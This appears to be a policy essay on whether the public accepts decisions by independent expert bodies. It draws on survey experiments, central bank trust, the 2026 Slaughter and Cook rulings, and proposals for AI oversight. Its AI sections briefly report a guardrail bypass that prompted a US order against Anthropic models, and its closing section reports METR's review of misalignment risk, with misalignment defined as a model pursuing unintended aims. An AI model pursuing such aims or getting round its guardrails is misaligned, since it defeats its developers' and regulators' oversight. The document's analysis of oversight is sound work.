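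A choice experiment gives people more specific options to judge. In *Bring in the Experts?*, Bertsou asked 7,357 people in seven EU countries to each compare two ways of making policy on one of five issues and choose the one they preferred. The options varied at random in who would design the policy, take the final decision and carry it out. One person might choose between a plan that experts draft and parliament votes on, and a plan that the government drafts and puts to a referendum.

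The computer assigned these roles at random, so the processes in which experts decided were on average the same in every other respect as those in which parliament decided. If people chose one kind more often, the reason must be who decided. The descriptions also didn't say what the policy would be, so nobody could pick the result they wanted, but some people may have guessed it. For example, they may have expected experts to favour strict climate rules.

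People were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a process if experts, rather than the national government, designed the policy. Having experts rather than a parliamentary committee carry it out also added 9 points. Whether experts or parliament made the final decision had no significant effect, but a referendum was about 5 points more popular than either. Bertsou concludes that simple questions about "experts, not governments" greatly overstate the demand for experts to decide.

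There were two exceptions. Poles preferred parliament to experts for the final decision by 8 points. On climate change, people in the seven countries together preferred experts at every stage, by 18 points for design and implementation and 7.5 for the final decision.

These results cast some doubt on Paul Tucker's view that citizens instinctively want politicians to make the big choices about values and distribution. Even on taxes and same-sex partnerships, people did not significantly prefer parliament to experts. But only about 1,500 people considered each issue, so the experiment could have missed a small preference for parliament.

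Vittori and colleagues instead told all respondents the same outcome. In August 2021 they asked 5,008 Italians to imagine that Italy was introducing an inheritance tax. Each respondent read one of twelve accounts of who had made the decision and who had given advice, then rated this way of deciding from 1 to 7. The researchers used answers to an earlier question about property tax to identify who was likely to approve of the new tax. They could then compare likely supporters with likely opponents, as well as one decision-maker with another.

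Whether people liked the policy mattered most. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports the same pattern in two other experiments. People found a decision by a government of experts alone no more acceptable than one by parliament, and supporters of the tax seemed to like it slightly less. But opponents of the tax found parliament's decision more acceptable if parliament had consulted experts first.

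Vittori et al. (2023) found that policies had more support when non-party expert ministers proposed them, especially among people whose ideology would normally lead them to oppose the policy. People may accept experts' proposals more readily than their decisions, because parliament can still reject a proposal.

None of the respondents in these surveys had to live with the decisions they rated. The Italian respondents did not have to pay the hypothetical tax they were asked about, whereas the residents who fought the Shoreham reactor expected to live near it. If disliking the outcome lowers acceptance even in a questionnaire, the effect is probably larger when the decision affects people directly.

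### When a parliament objects

Vittori and colleagues designed the Italian experiment so that every body that took part agreed with the decision, and they acknowledge that disagreement might change the results considerably. Testing whether the public accepts overrides requires cases where the bodies disagree, and very few studies include them.

*Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy* (Mazepus and Rimkutė, 2026) reports the closest survey, of 1,519 people in Finland and Slovakia in 2023. Respondents read that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had recommended how restaurants and food companies should store aged meat, and that their national parliament had then pressed it to change its advice. Some read that EFSA refused, and others that it promised to adjust its advice to suit parliament. Respondents then answered four questions, including whether they trusted EFSA and whether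 their government should accept its recommendation. The researchers averaged the answers into a legitimacy score from 1 to 7.

The comparison group, which read nothing about parliament, gave EFSA an average rating of 4.64, compared with about 4.2 among people who read about parliament's objection. The drop is about a third of a standard deviation, a moderate effect for a few sentences about meat. Whether EFSA refused or gave in made no significant difference. With about 760 people in each group, the study would probably have detected a gap of 0.2 points.

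So EFSA lost support because a parliament objected, and yielding did not win it back. This is discouraging both for agencies that hope to protect their reputation by deferring to politicians and for those that expect credit for standing firm. Mazepus and Rimkutė suggest that opposite reactions may have cancelled out, with some people admiring a refusal to yield and others finding it undemocratic. Telling people that the World Health Organization and other foreign agencies endorsed the advice raised the score by 0.2 points, but this effect was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for differences between the two countries.

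The experiment still did not test an override, because EFSA only gave advice and respondents were not told that it had taken effect against parliament's wishes. The dispute was between a European agency and a national parliament, so some respondents may have been defending their country more than their elected representatives. Only 28 per cent said they were very familiar with EFSA, and an objection might sway people less if they already knew the agency well. The researchers also took the comparison group from another experiment in the same survey and had not planned this comparison in advance.

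American evidence is more favorable to experts, but does not cover cases in which a legislature opposes them. Feinstein (2024), in *Legitimizing Agencies*, showed more than 9,000 people short accounts of how agencies had made rules on payday loans, truck drivers' hours and air pollution. People rated a rule as modestly more legitimate when they read that experts insulated from politics had made it. Reading that the president was involved had no consistent effect. Feinstein let participants decide for themselves what "legitimate" meant, and found that they could distinguish a rule's legitimacy from their own support for the policy.

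*Scaling Up* (Germann et al., 2022) examines the opposite case, in which politicians overrule an advisory body. The advisory bodies were mini-publics, which are small panels of ordinary citizens who deliberate and make recommendations. People considered a decision fairer, and were more willing to accept one they disliked, if a panel had taken part, but mostly only when the final decision followed the panel's advice. It seems that a visible disagreement between two bodies can cancel the benefit of involving both.

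An unelected institution can win acceptance for unpopular decisions. In *Why do people accept public policies they oppose*, Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005) found that the US Supreme Court was better than Congress at turning its legitimacy into acceptance. But Americans have known the Court all their lives, and a regulator that most people have never heard of cannot count on the same goodwill.

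### Trust in central banks

Central banks are better known, and the EU's Eurobarometer surveys have asked about trust in the ECB since 1999. Trust was initially high compared with trust in national institutions, then fell during the financial and debt crises. In *Explaining European Union Citizens' Trust in the European Central Bank*, Ehrmann, Soudan and Stracca (2013) found that factors that had already influenced trust before the crisis explained the fall fairly well. It reflected a worsening economy and declining trust in European institutions generally. *Crisis and Citizens' Trust in the European Central Bank*, which covers twelve euro countries from 1999 to 2012, reports that trust fell as unemployment rose, and fell most in countries on the euro area's periphery. Later Eurobarometer surveys showed a partial recovery after about 2014.

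Although the ECB's main task is to keep prices stable, *Who Supports the ECB* (Farvaque, Hayat and Mihailov, 2016) found that actual inflation had no statistically significant effect on trust in the bank between 1999 and 2015. This complicates the usual claim that the bank earns output legitimacy by delivering stable prices. People may instead hold it responsible for jobs, which it controls less directly. The survey question doesn't help settle this because, as Ehrmann and colleagues note, it doesn't measure whether people trust the bank to carry out its mandate.

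Someone can also distrust a central bank and still not want politicians to run it. For *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025) explained the Federal Reserve's role to about 1,500 Americans in August 2024 and asked them directly whether its independence "should be decreased or increased". Nearly half wanted no change, about 30 per cent wanted less independence and fewer than 20 per cent wanted more.

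The researchers then told a random selection of respondents that reducing the Fed's independence would probably give the president more power, and asked again. Support for independence rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some people had evidently wanted to weaken the Fed without considering who would gain power.

Their answers also depended on who that president might be. Among party supporters who also read that the other side was likely to win the election, support for independence was 0.44 standard deviations higher than among those told nothing. Among those who read that their own side was likely to win, it was only 0.15 higher. When the researchers surveyed some of the same people again after Donald Trump's victory, support had risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans.

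The wording somewhat favored the Fed. Before the first question, respondents read that high interest rates were "usually necessary" to bring inflation down, which is the Fed's own argument for high rates. The experiment also set the Fed against the president, so it does not show how people would choose between the Fed and Congress.

Party loyalty affects whether people think the Fed is independent. *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public* (Kuang, Weber and Xie, 2025) reports a survey of more than 5,600 Americans conducted on the day of Trump's inauguration in 2025. Those who thought the Fed shared their politics trusted it more and considered it more independent. Some people who call an institution independent may mean little more than that they approve of it.

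### Who should oversee AI

Recent polls, at least in the United States, show strong demand for AI regulation. In May 2026, 77 per cent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to deal with the issue (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Respondents agree less on who should be in charge, and their answers depend heavily on the choices that pollsters offer.

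Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) covers an early survey on a new regulator. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports strong support for one among voters in political battlegrounds. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, cites a Gallup poll on safety testing. Fox News and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked which part of government or industry should take charge.

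| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023, reported by Axios | Should a federal agency regulate AI? | 56% yes, 14% no |
| Gallup, September 2025, cited by Public Citizen | Should independent experts test AI products for safety? | 72% yes |
| Fox News, late 2025 | Who should oversee AI? | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11% |
| Annenberg, February to March 2026 | Should the federal government or the states take the lead? | 52% federal government |

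The tech industry came first in the Fox poll, but 72 per cent of respondents chose someone else. That is compatible with the 2023 survey, in which 82 per cent of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. The parts of elected government together received 61 per cent in the Fox poll, but none received much more than a quarter.

People could say yes to safety tests in the Gallup survey without taking power from anyone, since testing a model leaves open who may stop a company from releasing it. The result looks like the strongest endorsement of experts, but it may not show support for rule by them. It fits Bertsou's finding that Europeans want experts to prepare and carry out policy more than they want them to make the final decision.

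Opinion on AI regulation also divides by party. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Yet Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, with a Republican in the White House, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate it well. A new agency might likewise lose one party's confidence whenever the presidency changed hands, particularly if the president could replace its leaders.

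None of the questions in the table is about a case in which Congress votes to allow an AI system and an agency blocks it anyway. Pollsters could describe such a dispute to respondents, much as Mazepus and Rimkutė did for aged meat, and randomly vary which party controls Congress and whether the respondent's job depends on the system.

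## Court rulings on how far regulators may be insulated

Public confidence in an agency may depend on who can dismiss its leaders, and U.S. law on such dismissals changed on 29 June 2026. The Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may dismiss, for any reason, members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), announced the same day, the court left a governor of the Federal Reserve in her job by 5 to 4.

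Both cases were about removal protection, which Congress first gave to a major regulatory commission in 1887. The FTC's version, from 1914, allows the president to dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no party may hold more than three seats. A new president therefore had to work with a predecessor's appointees for some years.

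### The commissioner Roosevelt wanted to replace

William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman, joined the FTC in 1925 and told newspapers that the agency was "an instrument of oppression". In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt, who wanted someone friendlier to his New Deal, dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for the unpaid salary.

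In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate. Nine years earlier, in a case about a postmaster in Oregon, it had said that presidents may freely dismiss officials who carry out the law. The justices treated the FTC differently because they saw it as "quasi-legislative" in filling in the details of Congress's laws and "quasi-judicial" in deciding cases. Congress later gave similar protection from dismissal to officials at dozens of agencies, including the NRC.

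Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority in 2026, observes that Humphrey seems to have owed his post more to party loyalty than to expertise. Removal protection covers officials whether or not they are experts, so an agency gains expertise from it only if presidents appoint experts.

### The chain from agency to voter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by the 1935 ruling. Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion for the Supreme Court rejects her claim in four steps:

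1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully carried out.
2. No president can do this alone, so other officials use the power on the president's behalf.
3. Writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in court are all uses of executive power, and the FTC does all three under some 80 statutes.
4. Voters can hold the president responsible for these officials only if the president can dismiss them.

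Roberts quotes James Madison, who in 1789 described a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest officials to the president and from the president to the community. On this view, a commissioner the president cannot dismiss breaks the chain.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment and leaves it to Congress to create offices. During the ratification campaign, Alexander Hamilton wrote that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint". Roberts answered that "displace" may have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton was calling removal an executive power. Sotomayor relied more heavily on the fact that more than a dozen presidents had accepted agencies of this kind since 1887.

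She also denied that the chain had been broken. A president could already name the FTC's chair, influence its budget and dismiss a commissioner for neglect, and the agency's priorities had shifted visibly from one administration to the next. That is a good answer to the fourth step. A presidential election is also a blunt way to supervise a regulator, because a voter who dislikes the FTC's merger policy has only one vote to express that and their views on taxes and war. But the majority is more convincing about what the FTC does. In 1935 the justices said that it exercised no executive power, and neither Slaughter nor the dissenters defended that description in 2026.

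Neither opinion rests on evidence about whether consumers fared better under protected commissioners. Sotomayor asks whether the change will bring the benefits Roberts expects and concedes, "Neither I, nor the majority, knows with certainty." The judges were deciding what the Constitution permits, and whether an arrangement is lawful doesn't show how well it works. Studies like Koop and Hanretty's, which found higher ratings for more independent competition authorities, address that second question more directly.

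### What the majority left open

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The ruling covers only the FTC, and Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power. He set aside specialised courts such as the Tax Court, although under his reasoning deciding cases inside an agency counts as executive.

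He also did not say what happens to lower-ranking officials. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia University law professor quoted by the ABA Journal, called the majority's language "exceptionally broad" and noted that it made no exception for civil service protections, though older precedents still support them. These protections could matter more for expertise than those of commissioners, because most of the people who calculate doses and inspect welds at a nuclear regulator are civil servants. A president who could fire them at will could influence the technical findings as well as the commissioners' decisions based on those findings.

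### The Federal Reserve as an exception

Lisa Cook's term as a Federal Reserve governor runs until 2038. In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency accused her on social media of having committed mortgage fraud before she took office, and within days Trump announced that he had dismissed her. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history. The law allows a president to remove one "for cause" but does not define the phrase.

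The government argued that courts could not review the president's view of what counts as cause, and that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness would qualify. Roberts, again writing for the majority, rejected both arguments. He set a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Otherwise any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted on interest rates. The majority also rejected Cook's argument for a narrower list of permitted causes.

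The majority decided the case on procedure. Trump had not given Cook an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. An exchange of documents might have been enough. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out that presidents can still dismiss governors if they establish cause more carefully, and the lower courts have yet to decide whether Trump had cause to dismiss Cook.

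The broader holding is that the governors' protection is constitutional. Roberts traced it to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and whose directors answered mainly to private shareholders. The historical connection is looser than he suggests. The president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors but nominates all seven Federal Reserve governors. Congress also created no other central bank for about eighty years after Andrew Jackson vetoed the Second Bank's renewal in 1832.

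### Whether the two rulings conflict

Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined both majorities. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who voted against Slaughter and dissented in Cook's case, saw a "serious tension" between the rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). She thought the constitutional question needed more than a few paragraphs, especially because the government had not raised it. Justice Clarence Thomas would have avoided the question or struck down the governors' protection as well.

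The Federal Reserve also has the kinds of powers that made the FTC an executive agency. It writes binding rules for banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. If a president must control everyone who uses such powers, a long history of central banking is an odd reason to exempt the Fed. Sotomayor asked why the founders' fear of political interference should count only for monetary policy.

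The economic theory of commitment offers a better reason for the Fed's exception, and Roberts came near it. He quoted Hamilton's 1790 argument that a national bank needed directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", which is close to what economists now call time inconsistency. The evidence that presidential pressure on the Fed raises prices also supports this reason. Paul Tucker's tests would also distinguish a central bank with a clear inflation target from an agency that decides which business practices are "unfair". But if the law adopted this reasoning, courts would have to decide whether each agency solves a commitment problem, and a few besides the Fed might qualify. The majority's historical rule is easier to apply because almost no other agency has a predecessor from the 1790s.

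History also limits which powers Congress can give the Fed. Jones Day's *SCOTUS*, a law firm's summary, reports that Congress may not give the Fed new regulatory powers that are only weakly connected to monetary policy. Barrett asked whether all the Fed's existing powers meet that test. Bank supervision is the obvious one to challenge, although it is one of the few kinds of safety regulation where there is some statistical evidence that independence helps.

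### Congress does not gain what the agencies lose

By ending removal protection, the ruling moves control to the president, which may not satisfy people who object to experts overruling assemblies. Roberts argued that insulating an agency from the president tends to make it more obedient to Congress, whose committees oversee it and control its money, and he counted this against the old system. If he is right, ending the insulation weakens Congress, because a commissioner caught between a Senate committee and the White House now has a strong reason to side with the White House.

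Congress also cannot easily recover the powers it gave away, as Gorsuch warned. It delegated them by ordinary majorities, often on the understanding that the agencies would be independent, but a president can veto a bill to take the powers back. Overriding the veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. A president with 34 loyal senators can therefore keep a power that most of Congress wants to withdraw. Gorsuch wants the courts to revive old limits on how much lawmaking Congress may delegate.

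Under the two rulings, Congress can still abolish the Federal Reserve's removal protection but apparently cannot restore the FTC's. Kavanaugh said any end to the Fed's protection must come through legislation (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

### Quorums, votes and narrower laws

The Congressional Research Service describes several ways Congress could still limit a president's control of a commission, and warns that some could stop an agency from acting quickly or at all.

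| Tool | How it limits the president | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum rule | The agency cannot act with too few members, so the Senate can stop it by refusing to confirm nominees | The agency may be paralysed for as long as the dispute lasts |
| Supermajority vote | The president's appointees need at least one vote from the other party | One member can hold up an urgent decision |
| Required procedure | The agency must publish its plans, take comments or gather evidence before it acts | Good rules wait as long as bad ones |
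| Narrower grants of power | Congress settles more of the policy itself | Congress must pass a new law when circumstances change |
| Abolishing or splitting an agency | The president has less power to direct | Staff and cases have to move, and work stops meanwhile |

The effect of a supermajority rule would depend on whether it counts all the seats on a commission or only the members in office. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), nothing now stops a president from dismissing the other party's commissioners and leaving their seats empty, as Trump did at the FTC. Suppose a law requires four votes on a five-member commission where the president's party has three seats. If the president dismisses the other two members, the commission cannot act. But if the law requires four-fifths of the members in office, the remaining three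 can act on their own.

Even the stricter version restrains only a president who wants the agency to act, because one who wants it to stop enforcing the law can dismiss the minority members and let the quorum lapse. For a safety regulator, a lapsed quorum may be the greater danger. The commission could not relax its rules, but it also could not order a dangerous plant to close unless the law let its staff act in an emergency.

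Most of these tools also require a new statute, which the president can veto. There are exceptions, since the Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee and either house can refuse to pass a budget. Otherwise, Congress's best opportunity is when it creates an agency or grants a new power, because a president who wants the law may accept limits to get it. Epstein and O'Halloran's model suggests that legislators will delegate less from now on, since an agency's aims will follow the president's more closely. However, a law written narrowly to restrain one president will also bind later presidents, and legislators cannot know who they will be.

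### Europe limits the power, not the dismissal

European judges have worried more about how much discretion an official has than about who can dismiss the official. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged the charges it had to pay into a scheme that subsidised imported scrap. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let two private-law bodies run the scheme. The court ruled for the company. It held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that judges can review against objective criteria, but may not delegate wide discretion to make economic policy, because that would transfer responsibility to a body the treaty had not given it to.

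*Meroni* is one reason EFSA advises on a modified soybean while the Commission decides whether to authorise it. The ruling's limits on delegation resemble Tucker's demand for a clear, checkable goal, though the judges derived those limits from the balance of power between institutions.

The court relaxed the limit in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). After the financial crisis, the EU had let its securities regulator, ESMA, ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply) in an emergency. Britain argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. The court disagreed because ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability that national regulators had failed to deal with. ESMA also had to consult other bodies, and a ban would expire after three months unless ESMA renewed it. These conditions do constrain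 ESMA, but its officials still have to judge what threatens financial stability, and a court has little time to check that judgment in a crisis.

EU law can also insulate a regulator from a national parliament. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany for letting its government set the methods for calculating charges on electricity and gas networks, a task that EU directives reserved for the national regulator. Germany argued, much as Roberts later did, that officials with such discretion must answer to the voters through a chain of elected superiors. The judges replied that democracy does not rule out independent authorities, as long as legislation defines their task and courts can review their decisions.

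Germany's Constitutional Court took a harder line with the ECB in May 2020. By then the ECB and the euro area's national central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of public debt to push inflation up towards the ECB's target. The EU's court had approved the programme in 2018, but the German judges, by 7 to 1, called that ruling incomprehensible and refused to follow it. They reasoned that an institution independent of voters must keep strictly to a narrow mandate, and said the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the programme's benefits against its effects on savers, house prices and government borrowing. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB showed this within three months.

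The ECB does not answer to national courts, so it released internal documents through the German central bank. In July 2020 the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, voted by a large majority to accept the explanation, and the purchases continued. The judges had asked for reasons, but had not ruled that the programme was harmful or that parliament could stop it. Their request led the Bundestag to examine and vote on a central bank decision that it had no power to reverse.

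## What the record implies for AI oversight

The United States has no AI regulator whose members a court could protect or expose, yet its government halted two AI models in June 2026. In a letter, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic shut both off for every customer to ensure compliance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released Fable 5 only days before and that officials acted after discovering a way around its guardrails. The department lifted the restrictions 18 days later.

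The administration had relied on export control law in a way no previous administration had, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). S&P Global reports that Anthropic agreed the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set by statute. Ten days earlier, a presidential order on voluntary testing had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration's actions amounted to licensing anyway. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the country had no clear answer to who should make these decisions, or on what evidence.

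In the June order, a cabinet secretary overruled a company. No assembly had opposed the order, so it did not override one. Most of the proposals made since then would also let someone overrule a developer, which would override a legislature only if that legislature wanted the model on sale. The only assemblies they would overrule directly are state legislatures.

### Who could stop a model

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) proposes a five-member agency with power to make rules, demand reports, impose penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts would "probably" review those orders. He leaves open whether the agency should license models or take its funding from AI companies. He would like it to be independent, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* he thinks Congress probably lacks the power to make it so. The president could instead promise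 publicly to dismiss members only for cause. No court could enforce that promise, and a president would be most tempted to break it when the commission blocked a model he wanted released. The proposal is a list of tentative notes from September 2026, not a bill.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private evaluator, which would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. Congress would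 receive a copy of each suspension order but could cancel one only by passing a new law.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, companies could challenge a block in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. By mid-September the senators had not published the text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Punchbowl News, as relayed by Newsquawk, reported that they were close to proposing a bill at one point, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

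Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill, which would let a judge decide whether to suspend a model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask the federal district court in Washington for a suspension, and no other department or official could suspend a model. The threshold is again 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If the bar on other routes to suspension covers export controls, the government could not repeat what it did to Anthropic in June.

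In the EU, the experts can only issue warnings. Article 90 of the AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. EFSA and the Commission divide their work similarly for genetically modified crops, but member states do not vote on the outcome for AI models. The EU arrangement is the only one of the five that is already law. The Commission's power to fine developers of these models was due to begin in August 2026.

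### Federal moves against state laws

A federal campaign against state AI laws began with an executive order of 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge these laws and cut off some broadband money from states whose AI laws are "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also told the Commerce Department to list the onerous laws and the FTC to explain when federal consumer law displaces state AI laws. Both agencies missed their March deadlines, the law firm Faegre Drinker reports.

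On 1 July, two days after the *Slaughter* ruling, the FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to satisfy laws like Colorado's risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The argument seems to be that customers expect the most accurate answer, so a state law that changes the answer makes it misleading, and federal law against deception must then prevail. But a company could avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing the change.

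The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, also urged the FTC to withdraw its AI policy statement, which was still a proposal at the end of November. If the FTC adopts it, two appointed commissioners will be claiming to displace laws that elected legislatures passed, on a subject the agency does not obviously know more about than they do.

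The 2025 order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. The FCC's deadline was counted from the Commerce Department's list, which was overdue. Broadband Breakfast includes no FCC action among the main federal attempts up to the end of November.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act without waiting for a court to rule on lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, which is based on notices to consumers, in May 2026. EPIC says it removes many safety and testing requirements. Polis had had doubts about the original act since he signed it, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change.

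Congress has much firmer authority to displace state law than the FTC does. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. Its targets include safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, to be the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it pre-empted so much state law.

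In November Trahan called for a "floor" instead, which would let stronger state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January, and the bill is changing in that direction. Under a floor, someone still has to decide which law is stronger. If federal law required one audit a year by a licensed evaluator, and a state required two by anyone the company chose, courts would probably have to decide which protects people better.

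The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that pre-emption could remove state laws at once, while the federal scheme depends on test methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet. A safer statute would keep the state laws in force until the federal evaluators are working.

### Limiting models by perplexity

The cases of central banks, reactors and Flint suggest five questions to ask of these proposals. Can people measure the goal? Do they agree on it? Do the experts know enough? Are they independent of the industry? Can an elected assembly reverse their decisions? OpenAI and Anthropic have been arguing about the first question since November.

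The German news site KIberblick traces the argument to September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together, raising the question of how to measure speed (*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026). On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed an answer in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), arguing that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

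Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability p to each word fragment that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to guessing between two equally likely options. OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

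Under the proposal, each company would agree not to cross a given loss until its ability to monitor its models reached a set milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, endorsed common limits on 30 November but named no outside body to check them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to computing power because much recent progress comes from using computers more efficiently. The FRONTIER Act defines the models it covers by computing power, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

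Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

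Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a cap would achieve. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as the capability of the best such models (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the best models would otherwise gain 20 points a year on a capability index, they would still gain about 10 under a cap. The result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a cap gave those companies a stronger reason to improve the later stages of training.

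Paul Tucker wants an insulated agency to have a goal that people can monitor. An AI model's loss is harder for outsiders to monitor than inflation, because statistical offices calculate inflation from prices that shoppers also see, whereas each company measures loss on code that nobody else has. The two companies' figures are also on different scales. A shared secret test held by an outside body would solve that problem, but the measure would still leave out reinforcement learning. A low loss also doesn't make a model dangerous by itself, since a capable model with good safeguards may be safer than a weaker one without them.

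Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators consider a broader question, whether a developer has reduced risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is closer to what people care about, but no instrument can measure it. Even the bills' numerical threshold involves a value judgement, because treating 50 deaths as equal to $1 billion values each life at $20 million, twice the roughly $10 million common in American regulation.

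### What outside evaluators know

*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, October 2026) examines Anthropic's own claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

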